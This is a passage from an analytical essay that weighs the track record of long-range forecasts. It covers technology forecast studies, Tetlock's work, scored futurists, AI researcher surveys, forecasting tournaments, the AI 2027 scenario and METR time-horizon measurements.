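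But Koselleck thought people in the late eighteenth century already had less and less time to adapt, so Stiegler needed to show that people could adapt then but cannot now. As early as 1970, Alvin Toffler's *Future Shock* argued that people were suffering from too much change in too short a time. Stiegler was also writing about smartphones and social media, so if he was right, the horizon closed without superintelligence. Yet many people still behave as though it were open. American banks offer thirty-year mortgages, twice as long as any Florentine father had to wait, and many borrowers take them.

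## The track record of long-range technology forecasts

Single forecasts such as Halley's and King's prove little, because a writer can pick whichever ones suit the argument. Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, complained that most of the debate consists of believers in long-range forecasting listing a few old forecasts that look prescient and skeptics listing a few that failed badly. He was writing for Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), a grant-making foundation that wanted to know how far it could rely on forecasts of ten years or more.

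A fairer test is to gather many old forecasts, fix a scoring rule and count the successes. Researchers have done this for technology, economics and world politics, in periods when no singularity was in question. For large sets of long-range technology forecasts, they report success rates from 14% to 89%, though much of that spread comes from the scoring rules.

### One forecast under three rules

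Suppose someone in 1980 predicts that a new device will appear in 2000, and it appears in 2007. Some researchers allow an error of 30% of the forecast interval, which is six years for this 20-year forecast. The device had to appear between 1994 and 2006, so the forecast fails by one year. The same forecast passes if the device only has to appear eventually. Other researchers count a forecast as correct if the device existed by the predicted date, even if it arrived early.

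| Device appears in | Within 30% of the interval | By the predicted date | At any time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1992 | Fails | Passes | Passes |
| 1998 | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| 2007 | Fails | Fails | Passes |
| Not yet | Fails | Fails | Undecided |

A company deciding when to build a factory needs to know when a technology will arrive, while an agency choosing which research to fund may only need to know that it is possible. But counting a forecast as correct if the technology ever appears is a poor test of foresight, because a forecast that hasn't come true yet still could.

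Forecasts of quantities can also be scored either by date or by amount. One 1972 forecast in Muehlhauser's review was that carbon dioxide in the air would reach 380 parts per million by 2000. The level was about 370 in 2000 and reached 380 around 2005. Read literally, the forecast was wrong. Under the 30% rule it was right, because five years late is well within 30% of 28 years. Scored by amount, the forecast level was about 3% too high, and the forecast rise since 1972 was about a quarter too large.

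### Forecasts scored by date

*An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013) tested nine attributes of technology forecasts and found that only two, the forecasting method and the time horizon, had a significant effect on accuracy. According to a summary of the study in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018), about 38 to 39% of forecasts up to ten years ahead succeeded under the 30% rule, but only 14% of longer-range forecasts did.

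This drop is worse than it looks, because longer forecasts are allowed larger errors. A five-year forecast counts as correct if it misses by no more than a year and a half, and a twenty-year forecast if it misses by no more than six years. The success rate would therefore stay level if errors grew in proportion to forecast length, and would rise if they grew more slowly, as they would if random yearly slips partly cancelled out. A fall to 14% means that errors grew faster than forecast length, or that more of the predicted things never arrived.

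The main weakness is that the near and distant forecasts were about different things. People may make five-year forecasts about products already in development and fifteen-year forecasts about fusion power, so the drop in accuracy could come from the subject rather than from how far ahead they were looking. Kott and Perconti also note that the study excluded forecasts of more than twenty years as outliers, so the 14% applies mostly to the second decade.

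Carie Mullins, one of Fye's co-authors, later ran a larger study for Open Philanthropy, *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (2018). She took 761 usable forecasts from 16 documents, including *The Limits to Growth* and several United Nations reports, and was able to check 435 of them. She used the 30% rule again, except where a forecast gave its own range of dates. This time the success rate hardly changed with how far ahead the forecasts were made.

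The last column of the table gives the chance that a random guess would pass. Mullins put this at 21% overall, assuming that the event could fall anywhere in a span of 59 years, but the chance is much higher for longer-range forecasts. A ten-year forecast passes if the event falls in any of seven calendar years, and a thirty-year forecast passes if it falls in any of nineteen. On her assumptions, a guess would therefore succeed about 12% of the time at ten years and about 32% at thirty.

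| Years ahead | Forecasts checked | Successes | Success rate | Random guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 47 | 16 | 34% | 12% |
| 11 to 20 | 128 | 42 | 33% | 12 to 22% |
| More than 20 | 260 | 94 | 36% | 22 to 36% |

So distance did matter, even though the success rate stayed level. The typical error in years must have grown roughly in proportion to the distance, and the forecasters' advantage over a guess shrank from about 22 percentage points to very little. These results show a gradual loss of foresight and don't support a sudden collapse after ten years.

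The baseline is doubtful because few events are equally likely to fall in any of 59 years, and Muehlhauser did not find it convincing. Mullins also overstated her result when she concluded that every method beat guessing, because her test could only have shown that a method did worse. Forecasts from panels of experts succeeded 17% of the time, compared with 21% for guessing, but she still counted them as better because the shortfall was not statistically significant. Taken together, 152 of the 423 forecasts that remained after she removed outliers succeeded, which is well above her baseline.

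Mullins found that the success of forecasts varied more with their subject and method than with how far ahead they looked. Population forecasts succeeded 41% of the time, technology forecasts 37% and economic forecasts 18%. Forecasts from numerical trends succeeded 48% of the time, three times as often as expert forecasts. But nearly all the expert forecasts came from a single 1964 report by the RAND Corporation, so nobody can tell whether the method failed or only that group did.

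The notes to Muehlhauser's review, in Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be*, warn against drawing major conclusions from the Mullins study, partly because Mullins treated every forecast as a prediction of when something would first happen. That works for the invention of a device, but it is a strange way to judge a forecast that most of the world's people will still live in Asia.

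### Forecasts for a fixed year

In 1967 Herman Kahn, a nuclear strategist turned futurist, and Anthony Wiener published *The Year 2000*, which lists a hundred technical innovations they thought very likely by the end of the century. After the century ended, Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, asked eight experts to rate each forecast on a five-point scale, from "Bingo" at the top to "What?" (short for "What were they thinking?") at the bottom. Albright counted a forecast as accurate if its average rating was "Okay", the second-best rating, or better.

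Muehlhauser (2016) reports in *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from "The Year 2000"* that about 45% of the forecasts met that standard. The experts gave their best ratings to forecasts of cheap worldwide communication, business computers, satellite broadcasts to homes and the many uses of lasers. Forecasts of human hibernation, nuclear explosives for mining and cheap defences against ballistic missiles received the worst ratings.

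Whether 45% is good depends on how hard the forecasts were, and nobody polled other experts in 1967 to find out. It is easier to say that Kahn and Wiener were overconfident. They wrote that they would probably agree with 90 to 95% of the items. Muehlhauser considers a milder reading, on which they gave each of those items perhaps a 65 to 90% chance, but they were overconfident even on that reading. He finds the harsher reading more likely because they gave a separate list of "less likely" innovations chances of up to about 83%.

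All hundred forecasts looked 33 years ahead, so they can't show how accuracy changes with the time horizon. Albright sorted them into nine fields, including aerospace, materials, health and lifestyle. About 80% of the forecasts in computers and communication were accurate, compared with fewer than half in every other field.

Kott and Perconti, both of the US Army Research Laboratory, found a similar pattern in military technology. They collected 81 forecasts for 2020 from five works of the 1990s, one of them a novel by an army intelligence officer. Ten senior army scientists rated how far each forecast had come true on a scale from 0 to 1. A forecast counted as entirely true if someone in any technologically developed country had built and tested a working system, offered it for sale or put it into even experimental use.

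Kott and Perconti scored 81 forecasts, and the average score was 0.76. When they counted every forecast that was at least half true as a success, the success rate was 81%. It rose to 89% when they counted forecasts that had pointed to a promising line of research, whether or not the system existed yet. This last rule, the most generous, fits a view in the National Academies' *Persistent Forecasting of Disruptive Technologies* (2010) that a forecast can succeed without being accurate. That may be true for someone planning a research budget, but it makes the 89% useless as a measure of foresight.

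Kott and Perconti describe their result as much better than the 14% that Fye and colleagues found. The comparison is unfair because Kott and Perconti would count a system as a success even if it appeared fifteen years early or was a single prototype that no army ever adopted. They also left out vague statements and removed caveats, so "possible if research goes well" became "will be available". They had no baseline. Some of their items contradict each other. For example, one source expected electromagnetic guns on aircraft and another expected none, so one of the two was almost certain to be right.

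Very few forecasts cover even longer periods. Kott and Perconti describe a study of 18 scenarios for mental health care. In 1981, forecasters predicted that nine of them would happen and nine would not. Thirty years later, 13 of the 18 judgments (72%) had proved correct. Someone tossing a coin for each scenario would do at least that well about one time in twenty.

### Why computing was easier to forecast

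Forecasters did best on computing, even though it changed faster than almost anything else in the late twentieth century. The number of components on a chip rose from a few hundred at most in 1967 to tens of millions in 2000. This suggests that fast change alone does not make a technology hard to forecast. In the military study, forecasts about sensing, communication and command averaged 0.87, while those about weapons, armour and vehicles averaged 0.65. Fye and colleagues also found that forecasts about computers and robots were more accurate than the rest, but could not explain the difference from their data.

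The scoring rules may be partly responsible. If a forecast counts as correct whenever the device exists by the predicted date, rapid progress makes success more likely. This can't explain the result of Fye and colleagues, whose rule penalised early arrivals as well as late ones. Albright's explanation was that the trends towards cheaper and more powerful computers were already visible in 1967 and continued for decades.

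If he is right, a fast but steady trend does little damage to a forecast, while a change of pace without warning does much more. This is consistent with Farmer and Lafond's finding that the costs of fast-improving technologies are noisier, because a forecaster can misjudge the price of a computer in 2000 by a factor of ten and still be right that businesses will use computers everywhere. His view also implies that an intelligence explosion might hurt forecasters most in the field where they have done best, since it would break the steady trends they relied on.

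### Forecasts with a known chance of success

The psychologist Philip Tetlock avoided many of these problems by writing the questions himself. In the study behind his book *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), he asked experts to give probabilities for political and economic events. The possible answers to each question covered every outcome and did not overlap, so Tetlock could compare the experts with random guessing, which he called a dart-throwing chimp. For example, a random guess about whether a country's borders would expand, contract or stay the same had a one in three chance of being right.

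He later wrote that their accuracy "declined toward chance five years out", which people often repeat as if accuracy had reached chance. Muehlhauser looked at the scores and found a smaller gap between short and long forecasts than he had expected. The long forecasts in the book mostly looked three to five years ahead, because few of the ten-year questions had come due and none of the 25-year ones had.

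Tetlock's next study, the Good Judgment Project, asked about much shorter periods, but accuracy varied greatly between forecasters. According to an unpublished analysis reported by Open Philanthropy, ordinary participants did roughly no better than chance at picking the more likely outcome about 375 days before a question closed, so their prediction horizon on these questions was about a year. "Superforecasters", the participants with the best records, did much better than chance at that distance, and about as well as they did at 125 days, so their horizon was longer. Muehlhauser thought the figures were compatible with a fairly slow decline in superforecasters' accuracy over longer periods, but nobody has tested this.

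In *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics* (2023), Tetlock and three colleagues scored forecasts from 1988 and 1997 that looked 5, 10 and 25 years ahead. The experts had judged how likely various countries were to acquire nuclear weapons and how likely borders were to change. Specialists beat generalists on nuclear weapons but not on borders, where accuracy also fell faster as forecasts looked further ahead.

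This is better evidence about the effect of distance than the technology studies provide, because the same kinds of question recur at each range. Its weakness is that the events are rare. If two out of thirty countries acquire a bomb in 25 years, someone who says "no" every time will be right about 93% of the time without knowing anything about physics or politics. Tetlock and his colleagues chose such slow-moving subjects to give long-range forecasters a reasonable chance of success. The results may therefore be a poor guide to subjects where a great deal changes in 25 years.

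### Two verdicts on the futurists

Scorers have also disagreed widely about individual futurists such as Ray Kurzweil. Kurzweil counted 115 of his 147 predictions as correct and another 12 as essentially correct, for a success rate of 86%. In *Futurist predictions*, the programmer Dan Luu checked a list of Kurzweil's predictions that an admirer had cited in support of that figure, and calculated a success rate of 7%.

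Luu took his sample from Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists so he could not choose people who suited his argument. He gave the physicist Michio Kaku 3% and the business futurist Patrick Dixon 10%, and found several others too vague to score. He also added a few people with better records, such as the programmer Steve Yegge at 50%, but he admits he picked them from memory, which could easily have biased the comparison. Bryan Caplan, also in this second group, scored 100%, mostly by betting against other people's rash predictions.

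The research group Arb was more positive about the predictions of the science-fiction writers Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein than Luu was about those of his futurists. Holden Karnofsky, then at Open Philanthropy, used Arb's work in his 2022 essay *The track record of futurists seems … fine*. Arb and Luu disagree partly because they scored different people. Luu accepts that the three novelists did significantly better than his futurists, even under stricter marking.

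The rest comes from how the predictions were scored. Arb sorted predictions into clearly right, clearly wrong, and a middle group of ambiguous cases and near misses. Karnofsky left out the middle group when he calculated success rates. Luu would leave out only the ambiguous cases and count near misses as wrong. Suppose that out of 100 predictions, 30 are right, 30 are wrong, 20 are near misses and 20 are ambiguous. Karnofsky's method gives 30 out of 60, or 50%, and Luu's gives 30 out of 80, or about 38%.

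Arb and Luu also disagreed about what counts as a prediction. Arb gave full marks to the claim that computers' power to foster creativity "may well be utilized to its fullest". Luu would not have scored it, because "may well" is compatible with any outcome. He seems right, since counting a sentence that could not have turned out false as a success only raises the average.

Kurzweil is the only futurist whom both Karnofsky and Luu assessed. Karnofsky rated his record between "mediocre" and "fine", relying on a project in which LessWrong volunteers marked 105 of Kurzweil's predictions for 2019 from 1 (true) to 5 (false). Karnofsky took this to mean that 12% of the predictions were true. Luu points out that 12% was the share of all the volunteers' marks that were "true", and that volunteers had skipped whichever predictions they liked. When Luu averaged the marks for each prediction, only three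 of the 105 rounded to "true".

Luu's correction is fair, but his own method is harsh in a different way. If three volunteers mark a prediction 1 and a fourth marks it 5, the average is 2, and the prediction drops out of the top group even though most of them thought it true. Luu grants that using the median would be defensible. But the low score doesn't depend much on whether he uses the mean or the median, since 32 of the predictions averaged 4.5 or worse.

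Many of Kurzweil's errors were about trends. In 2001 he wrote that people were adding almost half a year to life expectancy every year, and that within ten years they would be adding more than a year. Luu puts the actual annual gain at the time at about 0.2 years in the United States and 0.3 worldwide. Dixon was roughly right about how far the cost of telephone lines would fall, but he concluded that families would have many lines in their homes. As with von Neumann's first guesses about earlier technologies, his mistake was about how people would use the invention.

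### Forecasts that nobody can score

These figures cover only the forecasts that somebody managed to score, which are an unusual minority. A forecast made in 2010 for 2035 can't be scored yet, so results at 25 years have to come from forecasts made in 2001 or earlier. The people who made them seldom had any training in judging probabilities, and usually had no reason to expect that anyone would check. Most gave no probabilities, so a scorer can't tell a confident error from a cautious one.

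Many old forecasts are also too vague to check. Muehlhauser quotes one from 1964 that a central data store "with wide access" would be in use between 1971 and 1991. The forecast was probably right if wide access means thousands of people, but wrong by decades if it means billions. Other forecasts are precise, but nobody kept the statistics needed to check them. Mullins could not verify 43% of her usable forecasts, even though Open Philanthropy had chosen the documents partly for their rigour.

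This selection probably makes the record look better than it should. The easiest forecasts to check are about things governments already measure, such as population, and governments tend to measure things that last. Forecasts about new customs or institutions are harder to check and were probably harder to get right. The record could also look worse than it should if people remember and score futurists mainly for their boldest claims. Muehlhauser found no large study of varied long-range forecasts that avoided all the problems he listed.

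The studies also don't count inventions that forecasters failed to mention. Kott and Perconti call this perhaps their most profound limitation, and say it is common to the whole field. A forecaster who listed ten inventions in 1990 would score 100% if all ten arrived on time, even if the list missed a more important eleventh. Popper's argument about new knowledge is mostly about such unlisted inventions, so high scores on lists of expected devices don't count against it.

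### Gradual decline, and what it leaves open

In *Googling the Future*, the ethicist David Sanford Horner argues that technological forecasting is "essentially fraudulent" because it has logical flaws that better methods and evidence could not fix. His main example is Kurzweil, who he says mistakes a local and temporary trend for a law. This criticism is a good one, and close to Popper's. But if forecasting were flawed in principle, it would be hard to explain why forecasts about computers did so much better than forecasts about hibernation, or why superforecasters kept their advantage for a year.

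On the whole, the evidence favours a gradual decline in accuracy, at a rate that depends on the subject. The only sign of an abrupt drop is the fall from 38% to 14% after ten years, and it disappeared when Mullins applied much the same rule to another set of forecasts. Farmer and Lafond's cost forecasts also lost accuracy smoothly. None of these studies can rule out a sudden drop on a particular question, because they average over many questions. If a hundred forecasts each fail suddenly, but in different years, the average will still decline gradually.

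The gradual decline in accuracy doesn't favour either side of the debate about the singularity, because all these forecasts came due in a world that human beings ran. Sceptics expect the same gradual decline to continue after superintelligence arrives, while their opponents expect it to last only until then and to be followed by a new and worse kind of uncertainty. Both views therefore fit the results for 1967 to 2020 equally well.

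The track record includes no forecasts that spanned the arrival of minds beyond human understanding, so it can't count against the claim that a singularity would make prediction harder in a new way. The studies do give a rough measure of how much less accurate forecasts become as people look further ahead in ordinary times. Anyone who later claims that superintelligence made forecasting worse than distance and the pace of change can explain will need such a measure to show it, ideally for the same questions and under the same scoring rule.

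## Forecasts of AI in surveys, tournaments and published scenarios

Forecasts about AI are the closest thing to forecasts of a singularity that anyone can already check against outcomes. If prediction were starting to fail in a new way as machines improve, the failures should appear in these forecasts first. But people may be predicting AI about as well as they ever did, and arguing more now that more of them care about the answer.

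### Always twenty years away

Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI*, collected 95 predictions of when AI would arrive. The most common dates were 15 to 25 years after the prediction was made, which gives some support to the old joke that AI is always twenty years away. Experts contradicted each other considerably, and their predictions were much like those of non-experts and old predictions that had already failed.

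The comparison with non-experts came from a spreadsheet error, as AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?* explains. Armstrong and Sotala had misread a column about how people arrived at their predictions as one about who was an expert, so Good and Kurzweil each appeared in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala accept the correction. When Armstrong sorted the predictions again, 54% of those from AGI researchers gave a date 10 to 25 years ahead, compared with 47% of those from futurists, 27% from other AI researchers and 13% from everyone else.

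So the people closest to the project were the most optimistic, perhaps because they knew more or because people who expect AGI soon are more likely to work on it. Most of the preference for dates a couple of decades away remained after the correction. Anyone who keeps predicting AGI in twenty years is moving the date back a year every year, and is probably giving what feels like a safe guess.

### Two questions that ought to agree

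Since 2016, AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, has run four surveys of researchers who publish at leading AI venues. It asks when unaided machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and when they will be able to take over every occupation. The table gives the years by which the combined answers put the chance of each at 50%. The early dates for occupations come from *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) and *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), and the latest dates from a Hungarian news report, Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026).

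| Survey | Respondents | Every task | Every occupation | Gap in years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2059 | 2164 | 105 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 |

The forecast dates for AI to do every task do not follow the old pattern. In 2016 the date was 45 years away, and by the end of 2024 it was 18 years away. The eight years that passed account for less than a third of that 27-year drop. All three revisions moved the date earlier. A good forecaster shouldn't be able to predict the direction of her next revision, because if she expects to move her date earlier, she should do it now. But three revisions are a small sample, and the respondents differed between surveys.

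The dates for occupations are harder to take seriously. Occupations are made up of tasks, so machines that beat people at every task could take over every occupation. The date for occupations should therefore be no later than the date for tasks, but in every survey it was at least half a century later. In 2024 the gap was 56 years, about three times as much as eight years of progress had shifted the date for tasks. Portfolio reports that the researchers who ran the survey don't know why the gap is so large. Before asking about all occupations in 2023, AI Impacts had people consider truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and then think of an occupation that would be among the last to be automated, which may have brought obstacles to mind.

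Turning the answers into one date also takes judgment. Respondents give only a few years and probabilities, so an analyst has to fit a curve to each person's answers and then combine the curves (Adamczewski 2024, *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*). For example, if three researchers gave a 50% chance within 10, 20 and 150 years respectively, the median would be 20 years and the mean 60.

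AI Impacts published its latest survey of researchers in September 2026, but they answered it in December 2024, and their opinions may have changed a good deal since. AI Impacts sent 19,874 invitations and received 2,052 replies, 1,580 of them from people it had meant to ask. The respondents were mostly academics, and researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented because those companies now publish less.

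### Experts against superforecasters

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, whose chief scientist is Philip Tetlock, held the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament to see whether people who disagreed about humanity's future could change each other's minds. According to the institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, the tournament ran from June to October and brought together specialists in subjects such as AI and nuclear war with superforecasters, who had good records on short-range questions. The 169 participants first made forecasts alone, then discussed them in separate teams of specialists and superforecasters, and later in mixed teams.

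Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that experts and superforecasters had four months and a financial incentive to share their best arguments, but neither group moved the other much. Longterm Wiki gives their median estimates of the chance that AI will cause human extinction by 2100 as 3% for experts and 0.38% for superforecasters. People who only wanted to be right should have learned more from each other. But no one will score a forecast for 2100 for decades, so participants could keep their opinions without much fear of embarrassment.

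The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probability each group of forecasters had assigned to the results AI systems later achieved. By 2025, the institute could score 38 of the tournament's 172 questions.

| Test | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
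| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The four results were connected, because better language models improved all of them at once. It is therefore fairer to say that both groups made one large mistake, about how fast language models would improve, than four separate ones. If the results had been independent, the superforecasters' probabilities would have implied a 1 in 32,000 chance of the combination, and the experts' about 1 in 500.

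The forecasters' mistake was more about which technologies would move quickly, as they didn't underestimate technology in general. Experts expected machines to be removing 0.6 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air each year by 2024, and superforecasters expected 0.32 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million. Both groups also expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to become far cheaper than it did.

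Across all 38 questions, individual forecasters did no better than the simple rules of predicting no change or extending the current trend. The typical individual was already past the prediction horizon, as this report defines it, at three years. The rules had an advantage because many questions were about slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that didn't happen. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than the typical individual's, but it still did not beat extending the trend.

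### The panel of 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute now surveys a standing group, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the panel's answers from April and May 2026. To count as AGI in the survey, a system must be commercially available, cost no more than five times as much as human labour, and outperform the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation.

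The median expert gave an 80% chance that, before 2100, most of the panel would agree that such a system exists. Assuming that happens, the experts' median date is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The superforecasters' median date is 2047. People often quote 2050 without that condition. Without it, someone with the median expert's beliefs would not reach even odds until about 2057, when the conditional chance is 62.5% (0.8 × 0.625 = 0.5).

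This is 15 years later than the AI Impacts date for machines that beat people at every task, even though the panel's definition of AGI is less demanding because it does not require physical work. The panel also answered more than a year after the AI Impacts survey, when AI had progressed considerably further. So the difference must come from who answered and how the question was asked, and it is large enough to hide any effect of recent progress.

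The panel is better evidence of how opinions are changing, because many of the same people answer more than once. In 2025 and 2026, its members rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on a ten-point scale, on which electricity is an 8 and the rise of humans a 10. Among people who answered both times, experts' average forecast rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, which cut the gap between the groups on this question by about half.

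The panel also forecast METR's time horizon. METR times skilled people on a set of software tasks and then gives the same tasks to AI systems. A system's 80% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes people, that METR estimates the system can complete 80% of the time. The best figure was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April 2026, and the median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, with an estimated horizon of 3.1 hours.

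Growth from 1.5 to 3.4 hours in about eight months means doubling about every seven months. Yet the median expert expected an 8-hour horizon in 2030. If the horizon grew from 3.4 hours at the end of 2026 to 8 hours at the end of 2030, it would double only about every three years. Experts seem to have followed the trend for a few months and then assumed that it would slow sharply. They may be right, but that assumption accounts for most of the difference between their forecast and a simple extension of the trend.

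An earlier round had a similar result. In late 2025, the median expert in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* expected the best score on a set of very hard programming problems to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed. A reader of the report pointed out that this meant solving 5 of 15 problems, two more than earlier models had solved combined. The experts were too cautious, but the small number of problems exaggerates their error.

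Some of the panel's percentages are easy to misread. One report said the average expert gave a 23% chance to a scenario of rapid progress by 2030. Critics objected that the experts had estimated what share of the panel would later choose that scenario as the closest match to what happened. The Forecasting Research Institute corrected the wording, according to a comment on its *Introducing LEAP*. A forecaster who was quite certain how 2030 would turn out could still answer 23% if she expected that share of the panel to describe it as rapid progress.

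### A year ahead

Forecasters who expected fast progress did better, at least over one year. At the end of 2024 and the start of 2025, 421 people forecast the state of AI at the end of 2025. Most were fairly new to the field, and half expected machines to beat people at every task by 2030. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares their median forecasts with the results.

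| Question | At the start | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7bn | $16bn | $30.4bn |
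| Americans who call technology the country's main problem | 0.45% | 2% | 0.6% |

Two of the five forecasts of test scores were almost exactly right, and one was too high. The largest errors were again about the technology's social effects rather than its performance. Forecasters expected about half the revenue that the companies earned and three times as much public concern as pollsters found. Part of the revenue error came from an out-of-date starting figure, but tripling the correct figure would still have given only about $19 billion.

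Bolder forecasters also overshot. Elon Musk predicted that AI would "probably be smarter than any single human" in 2025, which *2025 in AI predictions*, a post that grades such forecasts, rates as mostly false. Another forecaster gave a 60% chance that in 2025 one of OpenAI's reasoning models would solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of a set of famous mathematics problems that each carry a million-dollar prize, but none did.

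Researchers had expected such a result much later. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, they predicted that AI would solve problems of this kind in 27 years, according to VentureBeat's *Survey says there's a 50% chance AI beats humans at all tasks*. The median expert in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) gave a 60% chance that AI would solve or help solve such a problem by 2040. In late November 2026, the blogger thezvi reported in *AI #196* that Anthropic's Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpoge had proved the Riemann hypothesis, one of the prize problems, in a form a computer can check. If mathematicians accept the proof, the optimist's forecast was off by about a year and the surveyed researchers' forecast by more than twenty.

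### Scenarios that their authors graded

Some forecasters write a story instead of answering questions. The best-known example is *AI 2027*, which the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, published in April 2025. In it, AI systems take over AI research during 2027 and superintelligence follows within months. Eli Lifland, one of its writers, said in episode 50 of the AXRP podcast (2026) that vague statements are more likely to come true, but a specific story gives people something to test, even if that story is unlikely.

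In the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo estimated that measurable progress was about 65% as fast as in the scenario. OpenAI's annualised revenue had reached about $20 billion, slightly above the forecast of $18 billion. The best score on SWE-bench Verified in mid-2025 was 74.5%, compared with 85% in the scenario. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project raised its estimate of the overall speed of progress to between 70% and 90% of the scenario's.

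The group deserves credit for publishing numbers that could embarrass it, but it had many choices in how to grade its own predictions. The first grading averaged the predictions by category, and counting each one equally would have given a speed of 75%. The second grading dropped the old benchmark predictions, including the slow SWE-bench one, which may account for some of the improvement. METR's horizon was growing at 1.04 times the speed of a typical run of the group's own model, but at only 0.66 times the speed of the line on its published graph, because the graph contained a mistake.

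A single figure for speed also can't show where events took a different course from the forecast. In the scenario, the Chinese government had merged the country's AI projects by the middle of 2026. The group hasn't heard of such a merger and thinks it probably would have if one had happened. An outside grader judged three of the eight main claims in *Situational Awareness* (2026), another well-known prediction of AGI by 2027, to be on track. The clearest failure was the claim that freely available models would fade.

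Kokotajlo had earned attention with a scenario he wrote in 2021 about the years to 2026. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* says he got nearly all of it right. He expected American limits on chip exports in 2024 and an AI that could beat people at the board game Diplomacy in 2025, but both came in 2022. However, people remember his scenario because it did well, and nobody has counted the similar ones that did badly.

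The group moved its own dates later during 2025. In April 2026, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) brought Kokotajlo's median date for an "automated coder" forward from late 2029 to mid-2028. An automated coder is an AI so useful that a leading company would sooner lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI to write code. On Metaculus, a public website where anyone can enter a prediction, the median date for general AI came forward by a decade or more in 2022 and 2023, then moved slightly later during 2025. Movement in both directions is a good sign, because forecasters who always revise the same way are reacting too slowly.

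The forecast from one of the group's methods depends heavily on facts about the present. The method uses u, the speed at which engineers write software with AI as a multiple of their speed without it. Kokotajlo assumes that u is now 2, that u − 1 doubles every five months, and that an automated coder corresponds to a u of 20. Then u − 1 must grow from 1 to 19, which takes log₂ 19, or about 4.2, doublings. At five months each, these take about 21 months, so counting from August 2026, the method predicts an automated coder in about May 2028.

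But nobody knows what u is today. METR measured speed-ups as low as 1.04, which it thought were underestimates, while Anthropic's staff reported a speed-up of 4. With the same doubling time, the automated coder is forecast for 2030 if u is 1.04 and for the autumn of 2027 if u is 4. The group also assumes that companies and governments let AI advance as fast as is technically possible, so a deliberate slowdown would not prove its forecasts wrong.

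The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made almost the opposite long-run forecast in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to transform the economy over decades, as electricity did, because organisations are slow to change how they work, and they expect people to remain in control. They think high test scores are a poor guide to usefulness, so such scores are little evidence against their forecast. The AI companies' revenue is stronger evidence against it, though a firm can buy a great deal of AI without reorganising itself. *My AI Opinions*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, gives AI a 25% chance of being able to do 90% of office work by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045, a spread wide enough to leave room for their view.

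### Running out of test

By 2026 some AI systems had become too capable for the tests that forecasters relied on. METR estimated that Mythos succeeded half the time on tasks of at least 16 hours, and warned that its current tasks could not give reliable estimates above 16 hours.

A simplified version of METR's method shows why. METR assumes that a system's chance of success on a task that takes people t hours is roughly

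P = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β),

where h is the 50% time horizon and β measures how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. For Mythos, horizons of 3.1 hours at 80% and 16 hours at 50% imply a β of about 0.84. On tasks of 16 hours, such a system would succeed 50% of the time. One with twice the horizon would succeed 64% of the time. If METR had ten tasks of that length, it would expect 5 successes from one system and 6 or 7 from the other, and luck alone often makes a difference of that size. To tell them apart, it would need many more long tasks, and each would take a skilled person days to complete.

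A forecast can also fail because the measure it depends on is discontinued. Epoch AI reports that the 421 forecasters had to predict whether OpenAI would raise its rating of the risk from AI persuasion, but OpenAI dropped that category during the year, so the question had no answer. Even a measure that is still available may not help predict what people want to know. The AI Futures Project now relies less on METR's horizon because it isn't clear what horizon an automated coder would have, or even whether any finite horizon would be enough.

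### What ordinary fast change would do

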